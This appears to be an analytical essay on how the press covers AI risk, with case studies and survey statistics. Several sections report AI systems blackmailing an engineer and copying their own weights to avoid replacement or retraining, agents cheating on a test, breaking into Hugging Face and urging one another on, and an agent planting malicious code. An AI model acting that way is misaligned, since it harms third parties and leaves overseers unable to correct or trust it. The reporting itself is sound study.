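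The Washington Post reported, in an article carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer, that most AI experts say there is no scientific support for claims of "imminent danger to the entire species", but it cited no survey. Because that sentence refers only to "imminent" danger, a researcher could accept it and still think, like most of Field's respondents, that there is reason for concern. Pairing experts who disagree can also favour the alarmed side. One article set Bengio, who said he had trouble sleeping, against Meta's AI chief, who foresaw prosperity. A Fox News commentator complained that readers would remember the man who can't sleep. A reporter can avoid both problems by giving a survey result along with the question respondents were asked.

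### Does talk of extinction serve the industry?

Some critics think AI companies use talk of existential risk as a sales technique, and that the press has fallen for it. Kayser-Bril (2026) makes the fullest recent case in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, published by AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that investigates automated decision-making. In December 1953, American cigarette executives decided to answer the evidence against smoking by calling for more research. Kayser-Bril argues that AI executives do something new by talking about possible future catastrophes, which makes present harms seem small and makes the companies seem like the only ones able to control what they have built.

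Kayser-Bril's evidence is mainly about timing. Neither a 2016 US government document nor a 2021 European Commission document listed societal collapse among AI's risks. In spring 2023, while the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, executives signed open letters about losing control and about extinction. Musk backed the call for a pause but did not pause his own AI work. In September, von der Leyen repeated the extinction warning and, seconds later, praised the companies' voluntary rules. Kayser-Bril adds that she pushed to weaken much of the Act some months later.

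The media critic Jeff Jarvis made a related attack in September 2026. Downes (2026), in *They're Covering the Wrong AI Story*, quotes him as saying that news media "lap up the AI overlords' claims of suprahuman power" and treat company heads as intellectuals. Jarvis thinks the real story is the executives' philosophies, which include transhumanism (the hope of using technology to surpass human limits) and longtermism (which gives great weight to the far future). Downes finds the essay overstated and even crude, "but it's not wrong". Jarvis's criticism resembles Kayser-Bril's, but they explain the executives' warnings differently. If the executives are zealots, as Jarvis says, then they mean their warnings, whereas the strategists Kayser-Bril describes could issue them without believing them.

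Any such theory has to account for warnings from people who gain nothing when AI companies do well. Hinton left Google before he spoke out, Bengio is an academic, and two thirds of Field's respondents were academics too. Yudkowsky and Soares want to stop the companies' main work. Coxon's case is less clear, since RedState reports that he left Anthropic before his shares vested but still holds equity in OpenAI. Authors sell books and nonprofits need donors, but those interests are different from the industry's.

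The warnings also predate the companies, which therefore did not invent the idea. Melanie Mitchell tells Quanta Magazine that for perhaps 30 years, people have based claims of existential risk on the argument that machines would acquire a drive to survive. She thinks the argument is wrong, so she has no reason to exaggerate its age. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* appeared a year before OpenAI was founded and seven years before Anthropic was. This history is consistent with Kayser-Bril's suspicion that executives saw how well an existing story worked and promoted it.

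If fear of extinction helped sell AI, companies would have little reason to dismiss the warnings or back groups that attack the people making them. In a Verge article cited in *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023), Google's head of AI called scare stories about superintelligence stupid. LeCun spent years dismissing the danger while he worked at Meta. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that political groups backed by Meta, OpenAI and allies of President Trump now attack AI safety advocates as "doomers". It also reports that when somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, blamed incendiary "doomer" rhetoric.

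A narrower claim holds up, which is that a warning costs a company little and makes its product sound powerful if it leads only to voluntary rules, but could cost it a fortune if it leads to a law pausing development, such as the legislation Sanders has backed. That would explain why Altman signed the extinction statement in 2023 and his company's lobbyist was denouncing doomers three years later. Like Kayser-Bril's argument, though, this explanation is an inference from timing, and he has nothing like the record of the Plaza Hotel meeting to show what the executives intended.

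Company material can also shape warnings from people outside the companies. In a 2025 lecture, Hinton said a chatbot had copied itself to another server because it didn't want to be shut down. Quanta Magazine traced the story to an experiment in which researchers had told the model to pursue its goal "at all cost". When the magazine asked, Hinton said he had relied on a paragraph in an Anthropic system card, then defended his conclusion with the general argument for instrumental convergence. A reporter seeking an independent view of the experiment would have had to ask Hinton what he had read.

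### Who pays for the voices

In Tech Policy Press' *Your Guides Through the Hellscape of AI Hype*, Bender repeats a journalist's remark to her that nobody gets paid to combat AI hype but lots of people get paid to produce it. Criticism of AI companies does receive funding, however, much of it from people who fear superintelligence.

The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism pays early-career reporters to work in established newsrooms. Its *Tarbell Fellowship 2025* announcement offered nine-month placements with stipends of up to $50,000. The programme grew from seven fellows in 2024 to 16 in 2025, according to the Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*. The programme's largest donor is Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, which manages the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. The Future of Life Institute and the Survival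 and Flourishing Fund each gave between $100,000 and $1 million.

The arrangement drew press attention after a Tarbell fellow at NBC News reported that OpenAI had sent legal threats to nonprofits that criticised it. Tani (2025) revealed in *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* that OpenAI had complained privately to NBC. One nonprofit in the fellow's story, the Future of Life Institute, helps fund Tarbell, and NBC quietly added a disclosure. Tarbell's director, Cillian Crosson, says that it never directs coverage and that OpenAI was trying to discredit reporting it could not answer. Tani credits the fellows with real scoops, some of them critical of Anthropic, but thinks editors should hesitate before taking reporters paid by a group with a point of view. Moskovitz was also an early investor in Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, which makes disclosure more important.

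The Washington Examiner reviewed the 2025 fellows' articles and found that AI safety and regulation were among the most frequent topics. It did not compare the fellows with other reporters on the same beat, so the finding can't show that the funding changed what they wrote. The topics it listed include deepfakes, cheating, bigotry in AI models, self-harm and the energy use of data centres. Most of these are present harms, which talk of extinction supposedly crowds out.

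AI companies also give newsrooms money, mostly to use AI. OpenAI and Microsoft provided $10 million for a programme at the Lenfest Institute, half in grants and half in credits for their products, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Microsoft fund $10M Lenfest Institute AI local news project* (2024). Nieman Lab's *The Lenfest Institute launches $10 million AI news program* (2024) notes that OpenAI had announced a $5 million partnership with the American Journalism Project in 2023. Although these grants don't pay anyone to write about AI, they give publishers a reason to value their relationship with the companies, so readers have as much claim to know about the funding as about Tarbell.

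Advocacy groups have found that online creators reach far more people than the groups can on their own. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, the British nonprofit ControlAI's own YouTube channel got just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026, while a single paid collaboration got 1.6 million. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 media projects and plans to spend $100,000 a month. At the eight-week Frame Fellowship in Berkeley, creators had to devote 60% of their output to AI's effects on society, a topic that included job losses as well as catastrophe. Paid creators don't always agree with their sponsors. Hank Green, whose science channel ran a ControlAI sponsorship, said he leans towards thinking it "silly" that AI would kill us.

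The physicist and YouTuber Sabine Hossenfelder says a lobbying firm that would not name its client offered her money to warn that AI would destroy humanity. She was to follow a finished script that specified how frightened she should look, and she refused. Her account appears in a Chinese article, Huxiu's *谁在给我们制造 AI 焦虑* ("Who Is Making Us Anxious About AI", 2026). The article also reports that the Future of Life Institute spent $8 million on advertisements in key American states and that the pro-industry group Build American AI paid creators $5,000 per video.

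WIRED broke the story of Build American AI's campaign. According to the summary in IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat*, creators first praised American AI in posts about family routines and productivity, and later received suggested scripts about the danger from China. Some posts were labelled as advertising but didn't make clear who was paying. In November 2026 Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* identified more than 80 influencers on X who had probably taken money to promote articles that defended chip sales or attacked "AI doomers". Most of their posts disclosed nothing. The Midas Project, a watchdog that campaigns on AI safety, carried out the investigation. Cybernews' *Paid influencers pushed Nvidia’s China chip sales while attacking AI critics* notes that the investigation found no conclusive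 link to Nvidia itself.

Both sides pay for attention, and the available figures are too incomplete to show which spends more. The practical difference is that anyone can look up Tarbell's donors, while someone scrolling past an unlabelled post has no reason to suspect that a donor funded it.

### Remedies

The best-known attempt to improve AI reporting is Kapoor and Narayanan's checklist from September 2022. They read more than 50 stories from The New York Times, CNN, the Financial Times, TechCrunch and VentureBeat, and sorted the recurring faults into four groups: misleading comparisons between AI and people, exaggerated or untestable claims, uncritical use of self-interested sources, and neglect of limitations. Much of their advice is specific enough for an editor to apply on deadline, such as not copying phrases from press releases and not printing "90% accuracy" without explaining what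 it measures.

Kapoor and Narayanan's checklist has aged unevenly. One of its examples of an unjustified claim about progress is a 2021 New York Times prediction that chatbots would "eventually become truly conversational". ChatGPT came out two months after the checklist. The newspaper may well have lacked evidence, but an editor who cut the prediction would have removed something true. The checklist was written to catch hype, and a reporter could follow every item and still badly underestimate AI. Warzel's advice to concentrate on what is possible now, instead of hypothetical futures, carries the same risk.

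Princeton CITP's *CITP researcher Sayash Kapoor has advice for journalists covering AI* reports that Kapoor wrote a guide for the Columbia Journalism Review with the journalists Hilke Schellmann and Ari Sen. The Associated Press added a chapter on AI to its stylebook. Hao leads a Pulitzer Center programme that trains thousands of journalists around the world, according to Data & Society's *Challenging AI Hype and Tech Industry Power*. She advises covering AI like any other beat, by following the people and the money.

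There is little evidence that any of this works. *Eighteen pitfalls to beware of in AI journalism*, the AI as Normal Technology post that introduced Kapoor and Narayanan's checklist, reports no test of it. Barakat found that The New York Times relied heavily on industry voices more than a year after the checklist had criticised the newspaper, but nobody knows how many of its reporters had read the checklist, or what they would have written otherwise. A useful test would train some newsrooms before others, then have readers who don't know which newsrooms have been trained score the stories for errors in both directions.

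## When machine behaviour is described in human words

In their checklist for reporters, Kapoor and Narayanan warn about misleading comparisons between AI and people. This is usually called anthropomorphism, or describing a machine as if it had human thoughts, feelings or intentions. A reporter can do this without getting any single fact wrong, because the meaning of a test result can change in small steps between the technical report and the headline. Later accounts may leave out the set-up, including what the researchers told the model and which options they left it. They may present something the model did in a certain share of test runs as something it did once, to a particular person. They may also describe a pattern in the model's output as something the model wanted.

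Hinton's story about the self-copying chatbot left out both the order to pursue a goal at all costs and a company email the testers had planted, which explained the coming shutdown and spelled out how the model might copy itself. According to Quanta Magazine, Hinton concluded, "They want to survive like we do."

It is less clear how common such wording is. SciTechDaily's *Does AI Really “Know” Anything?* (2026) describes a study by researchers at Iowa State and two other American universities. They searched more than 20 billion words of English-language news for mental verbs, such as "knows", attached to "AI" or "ChatGPT", and were surprised to find few. But a search for mental verbs would miss "escape" and "go rogue", which were the subject of much of the criticism in 2026.

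### Facebook's negotiating chatbots

At Facebook, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues taught chatbots to bargain over books, hats and balls (*Deal or No Deal?*, 2017). Each chatbot had private values for the items, adding up to 10 points, and scored nothing if the two sides failed to agree. The chatbots learned first by imitating 5,808 conversations between people and then by practising against another chatbot, with points as the reward. In some experiments they were not rewarded for using good English, and their wording drifted away from it. One line included "Balls have zero to me to me to me". The researchers responded by letting only one chatbot in each pair keep learning and by mixing in more practice on human conversations. Their paper mentions the drift in a few brief remarks.

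A month later the website Co.Design ran an article on it, asking in the headline whether somebody should stop AI from inventing languages. The article correctly said that Facebook had chosen to make its chatbots stick to English. The next day Elon Musk called AI an existential risk, and a public quarrel with Mark Zuckerberg followed. The story then spread widely. Indian fact-checkers at BOOM traced how it reached Indian media. Inquisitr combined the odd dialogue from Co.Design with the plot of *The Terminator*, Tech Times linked to Inquisitr, a wire agency cited Tech Times, and most Indian outlets took the story from the agency.

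The Independent's *Facebook's artificial intelligence robots shut down after they start talking* (2017) said the chatbots spoke a strange language "only they understood". An early rebuttal, The Register's *Facebook pulls plug on language-inventing chatbots?* (2017), reported that The Sun had asked whether machines were taking over and that Australia's Seven News had announced an "artificial intelligence emergency".

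Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, called the coverage "clickbaity and irresponsible" on 31 July. He had already explained to Co.Design that the codewords were simple and that saying "the" five times, for example, might mean wanting five copies of an item. His colleague Mike Lewis told the fact-checking site Snopes that there had been no panic and that the project was still running. Lewis said that if changing an experiment's settings counted as shutting down AI, researchers would be shutting down AI every time they stopped a job on a machine.

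Lewis did confirm that the team had stopped the experiments in which the chatbots misused English, so The Independent's statement that Facebook "abandoned an experiment" was close to the truth. The worst invention, found in some versions of the story, was that the engineers had acted out of panic. Misbar's *Facebook Did Not Shut Down Chatbots Out of Panic* (2021) found that claim still circulating four years later, illustrated with scary-looking robots.

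### The drone simulation

In the same week as the 2023 extinction statement, news sites reported that an American military drone had killed its operator in a simulation. Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, had told the story at a Royal Aeronautical Society summit. In his account, the drone earned points for destroying missile sites, but a human operator could refuse permission. The drone killed the operator because the refusals kept it from earning points. After it was trained not to kill the operator, it destroyed the tower the operator used to communicate with it.

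The web address of PC Gamer's *Rogue simulated AI drone never turned on its masters after all* still contains the original headline, in which the drone goes rogue because the operator would not let it kill everything it "wanted to". The article quoted Hamilton accurately, and he had plainly said "We were training it in simulation".

But there had been no simulation. On 2 June the Society added a notice that Hamilton "mis-spoke" and had been describing a thought experiment from outside the military. An Air Force spokesperson quoted in Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* (2023) said the colonel's comments appeared to have been "taken out of context". That is hard to accept given what he said, and he bears most of the blame for this story. Still, the BBC found several defence and AI experts who had been very sceptical of the first reports,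 so a reporter who called one before publishing would probably have been more careful.

Hamilton added that the Air Force would not need to run the experiment to realise the outcome was plausible. He has a point, because if a system gets points only for destroyed targets, anyone who protects a target lowers its score. AI systems do sometimes earn their rewards in ways their designers never intended, which researchers call reward hacking. But a thought experiment can show only that a badly designed reward might lead a system to kill its operator. Readers who saw the word "simulation" would reasonably have believed that somebody had built the system and watched it do so.

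### Claude and the blackmail test

Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 describes a test in which researchers asked the model to act as an assistant at a fictional company and to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. They gave it emails implying that the company would soon replace it with another AI and that the engineer responsible for the replacement was having an affair. They designed the scenario so that the model could only blackmail the engineer or accept being replaced. The model attempted blackmail in 84% of runs when the emails described the new AI as more capable but sharing the model's values. According to the card, the model strongly preferred milder methods, such as emailing pleas to decision-makers, when the scenario allowed them.

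EPIC, an American privacy organisation, lists "Anthropic's New AI Model Shows Ability to Deceive and Blackmail" among headlines that make AI sound human. This headline is fairly careful, because the test showed an ability. Another on the list, "AI Might Let You Die to Save Itself", also attributes a purpose to the AI.

The blackmail story needed no retraction, because the card described the set-up from the beginning. The engineer and the affair were fictional, and 84% is a rate under conditions that researchers chose to produce the behaviour, so it is weak evidence of how often Claude would blackmail anyone in ordinary use. Yet dropping the number can also make the result sound less serious than it was, because a single case of blackmail might be a fluke but a rate of 84% can't be. The same card reported that the model tried to steal and back up its own weights, the numbers that make up a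 trained model, when researchers led it to believe that a hostile group would retrain it. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* mentions that result and points out that the developers caught it in controlled testing, whereas the next case happened outside such testing.

### OpenAI and Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI (2026) announced that its models were responsible. The models were being tested on their hacking skills, with some of their usual safeguards off. They got onto the internet, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke in to get them. OpenAI described the models as "hyperfocused" on finding a solution.

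ABC7 reported that OpenAI's technology had "acted on its own", and CNBC reported that the models "broke out". Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* collects these headlines and objections to them. Johannes Klingebiel, who works at a German media lab, complained that the companies were presenting the model as the culprit, as if to say "it went rogue, so it's not us to blame". Neither OpenAI's July statement nor its longer account in August uses the word "rogue". Klingebiel's broader complaint is better supported, because the July statement described the models' actions at length and did not mention that staff had missed any warnings.

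OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on 26 August, reports that an internal team noticed in late May that an agent was using an unauthorised message board and that agents were reaching the internet. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June and that on-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop. OpenAI also had a system for monitoring the models' written reasoning, but had not switched it on for these tests. OpenAI calculates that the version it now uses would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face.

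The August account also supplies missing background. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved correctly. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident, so the agents that caused the trouble were mostly stuck on problems that may have had no solution. Most had already got the required answer by cheating, but they kept going because they had read that the test would also check how they found it. OpenAI's version had no such check, so the break-in did not improve their scores.

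"The AI" was also many agents running at once, and they didn't all behave the same way. Some called the activity unethical and declined to take part. One hesitated to attack a real company, then went ahead after another agent posted the word "GO". OpenAI later measured how often a model would attack infrastructure during this test, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold with the instructions and software that ChatGPT's users get. "Acted on its own" is correct in the sense that no person directed the break-in, but people had chosen the test, removed the protections and let it run.

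### The Associated Press and its critics

On 23 September 2026 the Associated Press Stylebook, which many American newsrooms follow, posted a reminder that AI systems "do not think, feel, want or understand" and told writers to avoid language that gives these systems human characteristics. The Stylebook had given similar advice in its first chapter on covering AI, which Fortune (2023) reported in August of that year. Meir, in *AI guidance, terms added to AP Stylebook*, announced that the chapter would warn against giving AI human characteristics or gendered pronouns and remind journalists that people with their own biases and aims build these systems. The Stylebook still allows some descriptions of machines acting. Roush (2026), in *AP Stylebook expands artificial intelligence entry*, notes that the May 2026 edition describes AI agents as designed "to act autonomously" for a person or institution.

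People at three AI companies objected, and *AI Bros Are Having a Meltdown* (Landymore, 2026) quotes them with little sympathy. Alan Rozenshtein, of Anthropic's technical staff, doubted that a style book should make "such confident metaphysical pronouncements". Henry Shevlin, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, pointed to an Associated Press film review in which the robot Optimus Prime mourns and loves. He argued that people often use mental language without meaning it literally, and that a style guide should distinguish between using a word and believing it. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, went further, saying that AIs "clearly think and understand". He wrote that a definition of thinking is wrong if it excludes something that can solve a Millennium Problem by itself.

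The defence came a month later in *AI Can’t Really ‘Go Rogue’*, a column by Anika Collier Navaroli in Columbia Journalism Review. On holiday, a young relative of hers had got an iPad onto the hotel's internet by remembering that the password was a surname and room number. Navaroli points out that nobody would say the child had escaped containment or attained superintelligence. More seriously, she argues that AI companies avoid responsibility for flaws that people designed into their products by describing those products as human-like, and that journalists who borrow the language help them do it. She repeats the Associated Press' advice to explain what a system does, how well it works, who built it and whom it could affect.

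Navaroli's story about the child and the password is a good argument against the phrase "escape containment", which makes an ordinary act sound like science fiction. But it doesn't work well as an argument against mental words, because she explains the child's success by good pattern recognition and "a ton of motivation". Children do have motives, and this one's explains why the child bothered with the password.

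### Experience, prediction and responsibility

If a reporter writes that OpenAI's models "wanted the answers", someone could object that the models have no experiences, that "wanted" doesn't help predict what they do, or that the sentence excuses OpenAI. These objections need different evidence, but people arguing over the Stylebook treat them as one.

Rozenshtein is right about experience. There is no accepted test for whether a model is conscious, a point made in a Russian article on the dispute, *Можно ли говорить, что ИИ «думает» и «понимает»?* ("Can One Say That AI 'Thinks' and 'Understands'?"). Some scientists do have reasons for saying firmly that models are not conscious. The cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo tells Quanta Magazine that a machine would care about surviving only if it had something like a body, with parts that depended on one another and could fail. His theory is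 serious but not settled. The Associated Press could tell reporters not to write that a model feels anything, on the grounds that nobody knows whether it does, rather than declaring that it doesn't.

The Stylebook's four verbs also differ in what they imply. "Feel" nearly always implies experience, while "understand" often just means being able to do the work. Dean Ball's argument from mathematics is a good one for using "understand" in that sense, but it is irrelevant to "feel". Such verbs are hard to avoid altogether. Even the neutral wording suggested in the Russian article, that the system "correctly interprets the request", describes something minds do.

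How well a mental word predicts behaviour depends on the word and the case. Lewis and colleagues themselves wrote that their chatbots had "learnt to deceive", meaning that a chatbot would feign interest in an item worth nothing to it and later give it up as if making a concession. Someone who knew this would bargain more carefully against the chatbot, but would be wrong to expect it to plot against Facebook. Likewise, "the agents were trying to pass the test" explains why OpenAI's models kept going after they had the answer, and a security team could have used that description to predict what the models might look for next. "They want to survive" predicts much more, that models will resist shutdown whatever their instructions, and the test behind Hinton's story is poor evidence for that. Melanie Mitchell objects to the general argument on the grounds that a person sent to fetch coffee doesn't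 start by accumulating all the world's resources.

The computer scientist Drew McDermott complained in 1976 about "wishful mnemonics", such as naming part of a program UNDERSTAND. He suggested calling it G0034 and then trying to convince people that it understood something. Bender and Inie (2026), in *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, extend his complaint to "reasoning", "ignore" and even "asked the chatbot". They recommend describing what people use a system to do, and saying what it is "good for" instead of what it is "good at". This works well when a tool is working as intended, but less well for the July 2026 break-in. OpenAI was using its models to measure their hacking ability, and a sentence that described only that use would leave out the break-in.

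The complaint about responsibility is the best reason for the Associated Press' advice. In *‘Going rogue’*, a Fortune column published that summer, Kamal Ahmed (2026) argues that it suits AI companies if the public believes their agents act autonomously, because human responsibility then seems to disappear. He quotes the researcher Kate Crawford on a "shell game" in which designers, deployers, business clients and users can each blame somebody else. A small example is the Wall Street Journal alert that credited ChatGPT with "a stunning moment of self reflection" for having "admitted" to fuelling a man's delusions. *Stop Pretending Chatbots Have Feelings* objects that such coverage blames the chatbot instead of the company that built it. The chatbot's output is no substitute for an admission by OpenAI, which decides how ChatGPT works.

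A report can use mental words and still make clear who did what. OpenAI's August account is full of them, describing agents that forget their qualms and respect one another's commands, and it also contains the fullest list of OpenAI's own failures. The plainer phrase "security incident", from the July statement, names no one. A reporter could write that OpenAI tested its models' hacking skills with safeguards off, and that the models broke into another company looking for the answers. That sentence covers what the company and the models each did, without implying anything about whether a model can want something.

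### "Just autocomplete"

Ackerman and Strickland, editors at IEEE Spectrum, advise readers to treat the next rogue-AI story with some scepticism. Such scepticism would have helped readers with the Facebook and drone stories, but in July 2026 it led some people to dismiss a break-in that both companies had confirmed. Platformer's author, who discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, posted about the incident on Bluesky. Users replied that it was marketing, that agents have no agency, or that the model was "not sentient" and had merely learned from hacker stories on Reddit.

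Software can do damage without having intentions, as computer viruses do. The argument behind the last two replies is roughly that a language model only predicts likely words, as autocomplete does on a phone, so it has no intentions and there is nothing to worry about. Even if the model does only predict words and has no intentions, it doesn't follow that it is harmless. As Platformer puts it, a company whose servers an AI is hacking probably won't care whether it is sentient. Mitchell rejects the idea that chatbots have a survival instinct, yet she tells Quanta Magazine that a system with access to someone's bank account could have catastrophic effects "even if they're just role-playing".

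The comparison with autocomplete also leaves out how developers train and use these models. Text on a phone's screen does nothing until somebody sends it, whereas OpenAI had connected its models to software that carried out the commands they wrote. Besides training the models to imitate text, OpenAI had rewarded them for results, as Facebook had done with its chatbots nine years earlier. OpenAI found that this training had reinforced some complex forms of cheating, which may have made the later behaviour more likely.

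A milder version of the argument is that AI systems only do what people tell them. Anil Seth told the BBC that the agents in an Anthropic incident "were just doing exactly what human beings told them to do", as Ahmed reports. Seth wanted to discourage talk of machines going rogue because he thinks such talk makes AI harder to control. But his description does not fit every incident. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found that one agent had tried "without specific prompting" to insert malicious code into an open-source project. The agent also invented online identities to pressure the project's maintainer, who spotted the code and rejected it.

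Anthropomorphism can exaggerate the threat from AI, as Davis warned in *AI needs a new vocabulary*, published in the trade magazine Editor & Publisher in November 2026. The autocomplete argument understates the threat through the same error of inferring what a machine can do from whether it has a mind.

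## How probabilities and forecasts change on the way to a headline

Anyone who gives a probability of catastrophe is answering a particular question, and people who repeat the number often change or omit that question. The best-known example is the claim that half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance of human extinction.

### Half of AI researchers

The claim comes from a survey that AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, ran in the summer of 2022. According to its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), the group contacted about 4,271 people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two major machine-learning conferences, and 738 (17%) responded. In its broadest question about disaster, the group asked respondents to assume that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and then to estimate how likely various long-run results would be.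 The median answer for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" was 5%. Of the respondents, 48% gave it at least 10%, and a quarter gave it zero.

AI Impacts also put more direct questions to small random groups. In one group, 149 people estimated the chance that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and their median answer was 5%. In another, 162 people estimated the chance of the same outcome resulting from "human inability to control future advanced AI systems", and their median answer was 10% (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2025).

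In March 2023 the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit co-founded by Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, released *The AI Dilemma*, a talk the two had been giving to media organisations and heads of institutions. Its first takeaway is that half of AI researchers see a 10% or greater chance that humans will go extinct because they cannot control AI. That matches the control question, on which at least 81 of the 162 respondents must have answered 10% or more. But the talk left out disempowerment, so it presented the answers of any researchers who had imagined people surviving without power as estimates of extinction.

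A month later Max Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, also left out the part about control. He wrote in a TIME opinion piece, *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI* (Tegmark, 2023), that half of AI researchers give AI at least a 10% chance of causing human extinction. The median answer to that question was 5%. The most careful version came from the NBC presenter Lester Holt, in a televised interview with Harris and Raskin transcribed in *Video Link*. He said "nearly half" and "an extremely bad outcome like human extinction", which almost exactly matches the result of the broad question.

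The claim usually came with a comparison. The talk, as transcribed in The Singju Post, described a plane that half of the engineers who built it give a 10% chance of going down. Tegmark made a similar comparison using an asteroid and half of all astronomers. Both comparisons make the risk easy to grasp, but they also imply knowledge that the respondents didn't have. Astronomers can calculate an orbit and aircraft engineers have crash records, while these researchers were guessing about machines that nobody had built.

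The small number of answers is less of a problem than it sounds. AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, as its *FAQ* (2025) explains, so the other respondents never saw the control question. With 162 random answers, a share of 50% has a margin of error of about eight percentage points. A bigger concern is that 83% of the people contacted never responded to the survey.

### The larger survey

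In October 2023 AI Impacts wrote to around 20,000 researchers from six publication venues, and 2,778 of them took part, or 15%. Grace and colleagues give results for both years:

| Outcome in the question | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad long-run result, such as extinction | 559 answers, median 5%, 48% said 10% or more | 2,704 answers, median 5%, 38% said 10% or more |
| Extinction or similar disempowerment caused by AI | 149 answers, median 5% | 1,321 answers, median 5%, 47% said 10% or more |
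| The same, caused by human inability to control AI | 162 answers, median 10% | 661 answers, median 10%, 51% said 10% or more |
| Extinction or similar disempowerment caused by AI within 100 years | Not asked | 655 answers, median 5%, 41% said 10% or more |

The control question had the higher median in both years, which is illogical because losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction. AI Impacts suggested in 2022 that this could be chance, because different people answered each question. It could also be the representativeness heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how well it fits a familiar picture. In 2023, the share of people who answered 10% or more was only four percentage points higher for the control question, but this was enough to double the median from 5% to 10%, presumably because people tend to answer in round numbers.

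An updated version of the "half" claim could have used 51% or 38%, depending on the question. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024 but in October 2025 still said the results were forthcoming. Its FAQ also mentions a survey by O'Donovan and colleagues (2025) that was 53% larger but had a response rate of 4%.

### Three statistics from the same answers

Suppose ten researchers put the chance of extinction at 0, 1, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 10, 20 and 90%. The median, halfway along the list, is 5%. The mean is the total, 144, divided by ten, or 14.4%. Four of the ten answers are at least 10%. All three statistics are true, and each makes a different headline:

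| Statistic | Possible headline |
|---|---|
| Median of 5% | Researchers put the risk of extinction at 5% |
| Mean of 14.4% | AI has a one-in-seven chance of wiping us out, say researchers |
| Four in ten at 10% or more | 40% of AI researchers see a serious risk of extinction |

The one answer of 90% greatly raises the mean, which would be 6% without it. Readers can't learn from any of the headlines that six of the ten researchers said 5% or less.

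These answers are made up, but real ones are similar. On the 2023 question about the next 100 years, the median was 5% and 41% of respondents answered at least 10%, while *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives a mean of 14.4%.

Most news stories about the 2023 survey used the median. Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There’s a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction* presents the median of widely varying guesses as a joint finding. The article opens by describing the 5% as the chance of AI becoming uncontrollable and wiping out humanity, although the question about control had a median of 10%. IFLScience's *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity* called 5% the mean. The mean for the general question was 16.2%, more than three times as high, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). Readers could also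 take 5% to be the share of researchers who expect disaster, a misreading that AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* warns against.

### Did the survey exaggerate?

Several researchers quoted in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* said the survey itself was slanted. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part because he thought many questions came from an "AI-doomer" perspective. Some questions were based on the assumption that machines would eventually outperform humans at everything, which not every researcher believes. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part but regretted it because the questions did not specify how extinction would happen. Others pointed out that AI Impacts has received money from effective altruist funders.

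Dietterich is right about the broad question, but the direct questions about extinction contain no such assumption and got similar answers. There is also good evidence that the result didn't come from worried researchers being more likely to respond. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and about 95% of those who answered at least one question finished the survey. Respondents who had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same 5% median as everyone else. By contrast, a self-selected audience at a public event on AI risk at Harvard gave a mean of 50.5% when asked nearly the same question before the event began.

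A more serious problem is how much the answers depend on wording. In 2023 researchers gave a 50% chance that machines could outperform humans at every task by 2047, but they gave the same chance for every occupation only by 2116, even though an occupation is roughly a set of tasks. People who named the year when the chance would reach 50% gave dates half as far away as people who gave probabilities for fixed years. Grace and colleagues also cite an experiment in which college graduates estimated existential risk from AI. Those who first saw the odds of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X" gave estimates nearly a million times lower than the others did.

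AI Impacts doubts that its respondents wrote 5% when they meant something tiny, because a person who thinks the chance is 0.0001% and wants a whole number would write 0 or 1. That seems right, but it only shows that they meant what they wrote. Grace and colleagues say that these experts don't appear to be accurate forecasters, and concede in the FAQ that nobody knows how much of the 5% is literal extinction and how much is disempowerment. A fair summary would be that a typical AI researcher, when asked, does not treat the risk of a permanent catastrophe as negligible. This is worth knowing because people used to say that nobody who worked in AI was worried.

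### p(doom) in a news story

The numbers that journalists collect from famous people are harder to interpret than the survey's, because those people may not have been asked the same question. *The Economics of p(doom)* gives Hinton's estimate as about 50%, while *The AI Risk Spectrum* gives it as 10–20%, though both draw on PauseAI's list. He may have changed his mind or been answering a different question. *The AI Risk Spectrum* points out that "doom" can mean extinction, permanent disempowerment or any existential catastrophe.

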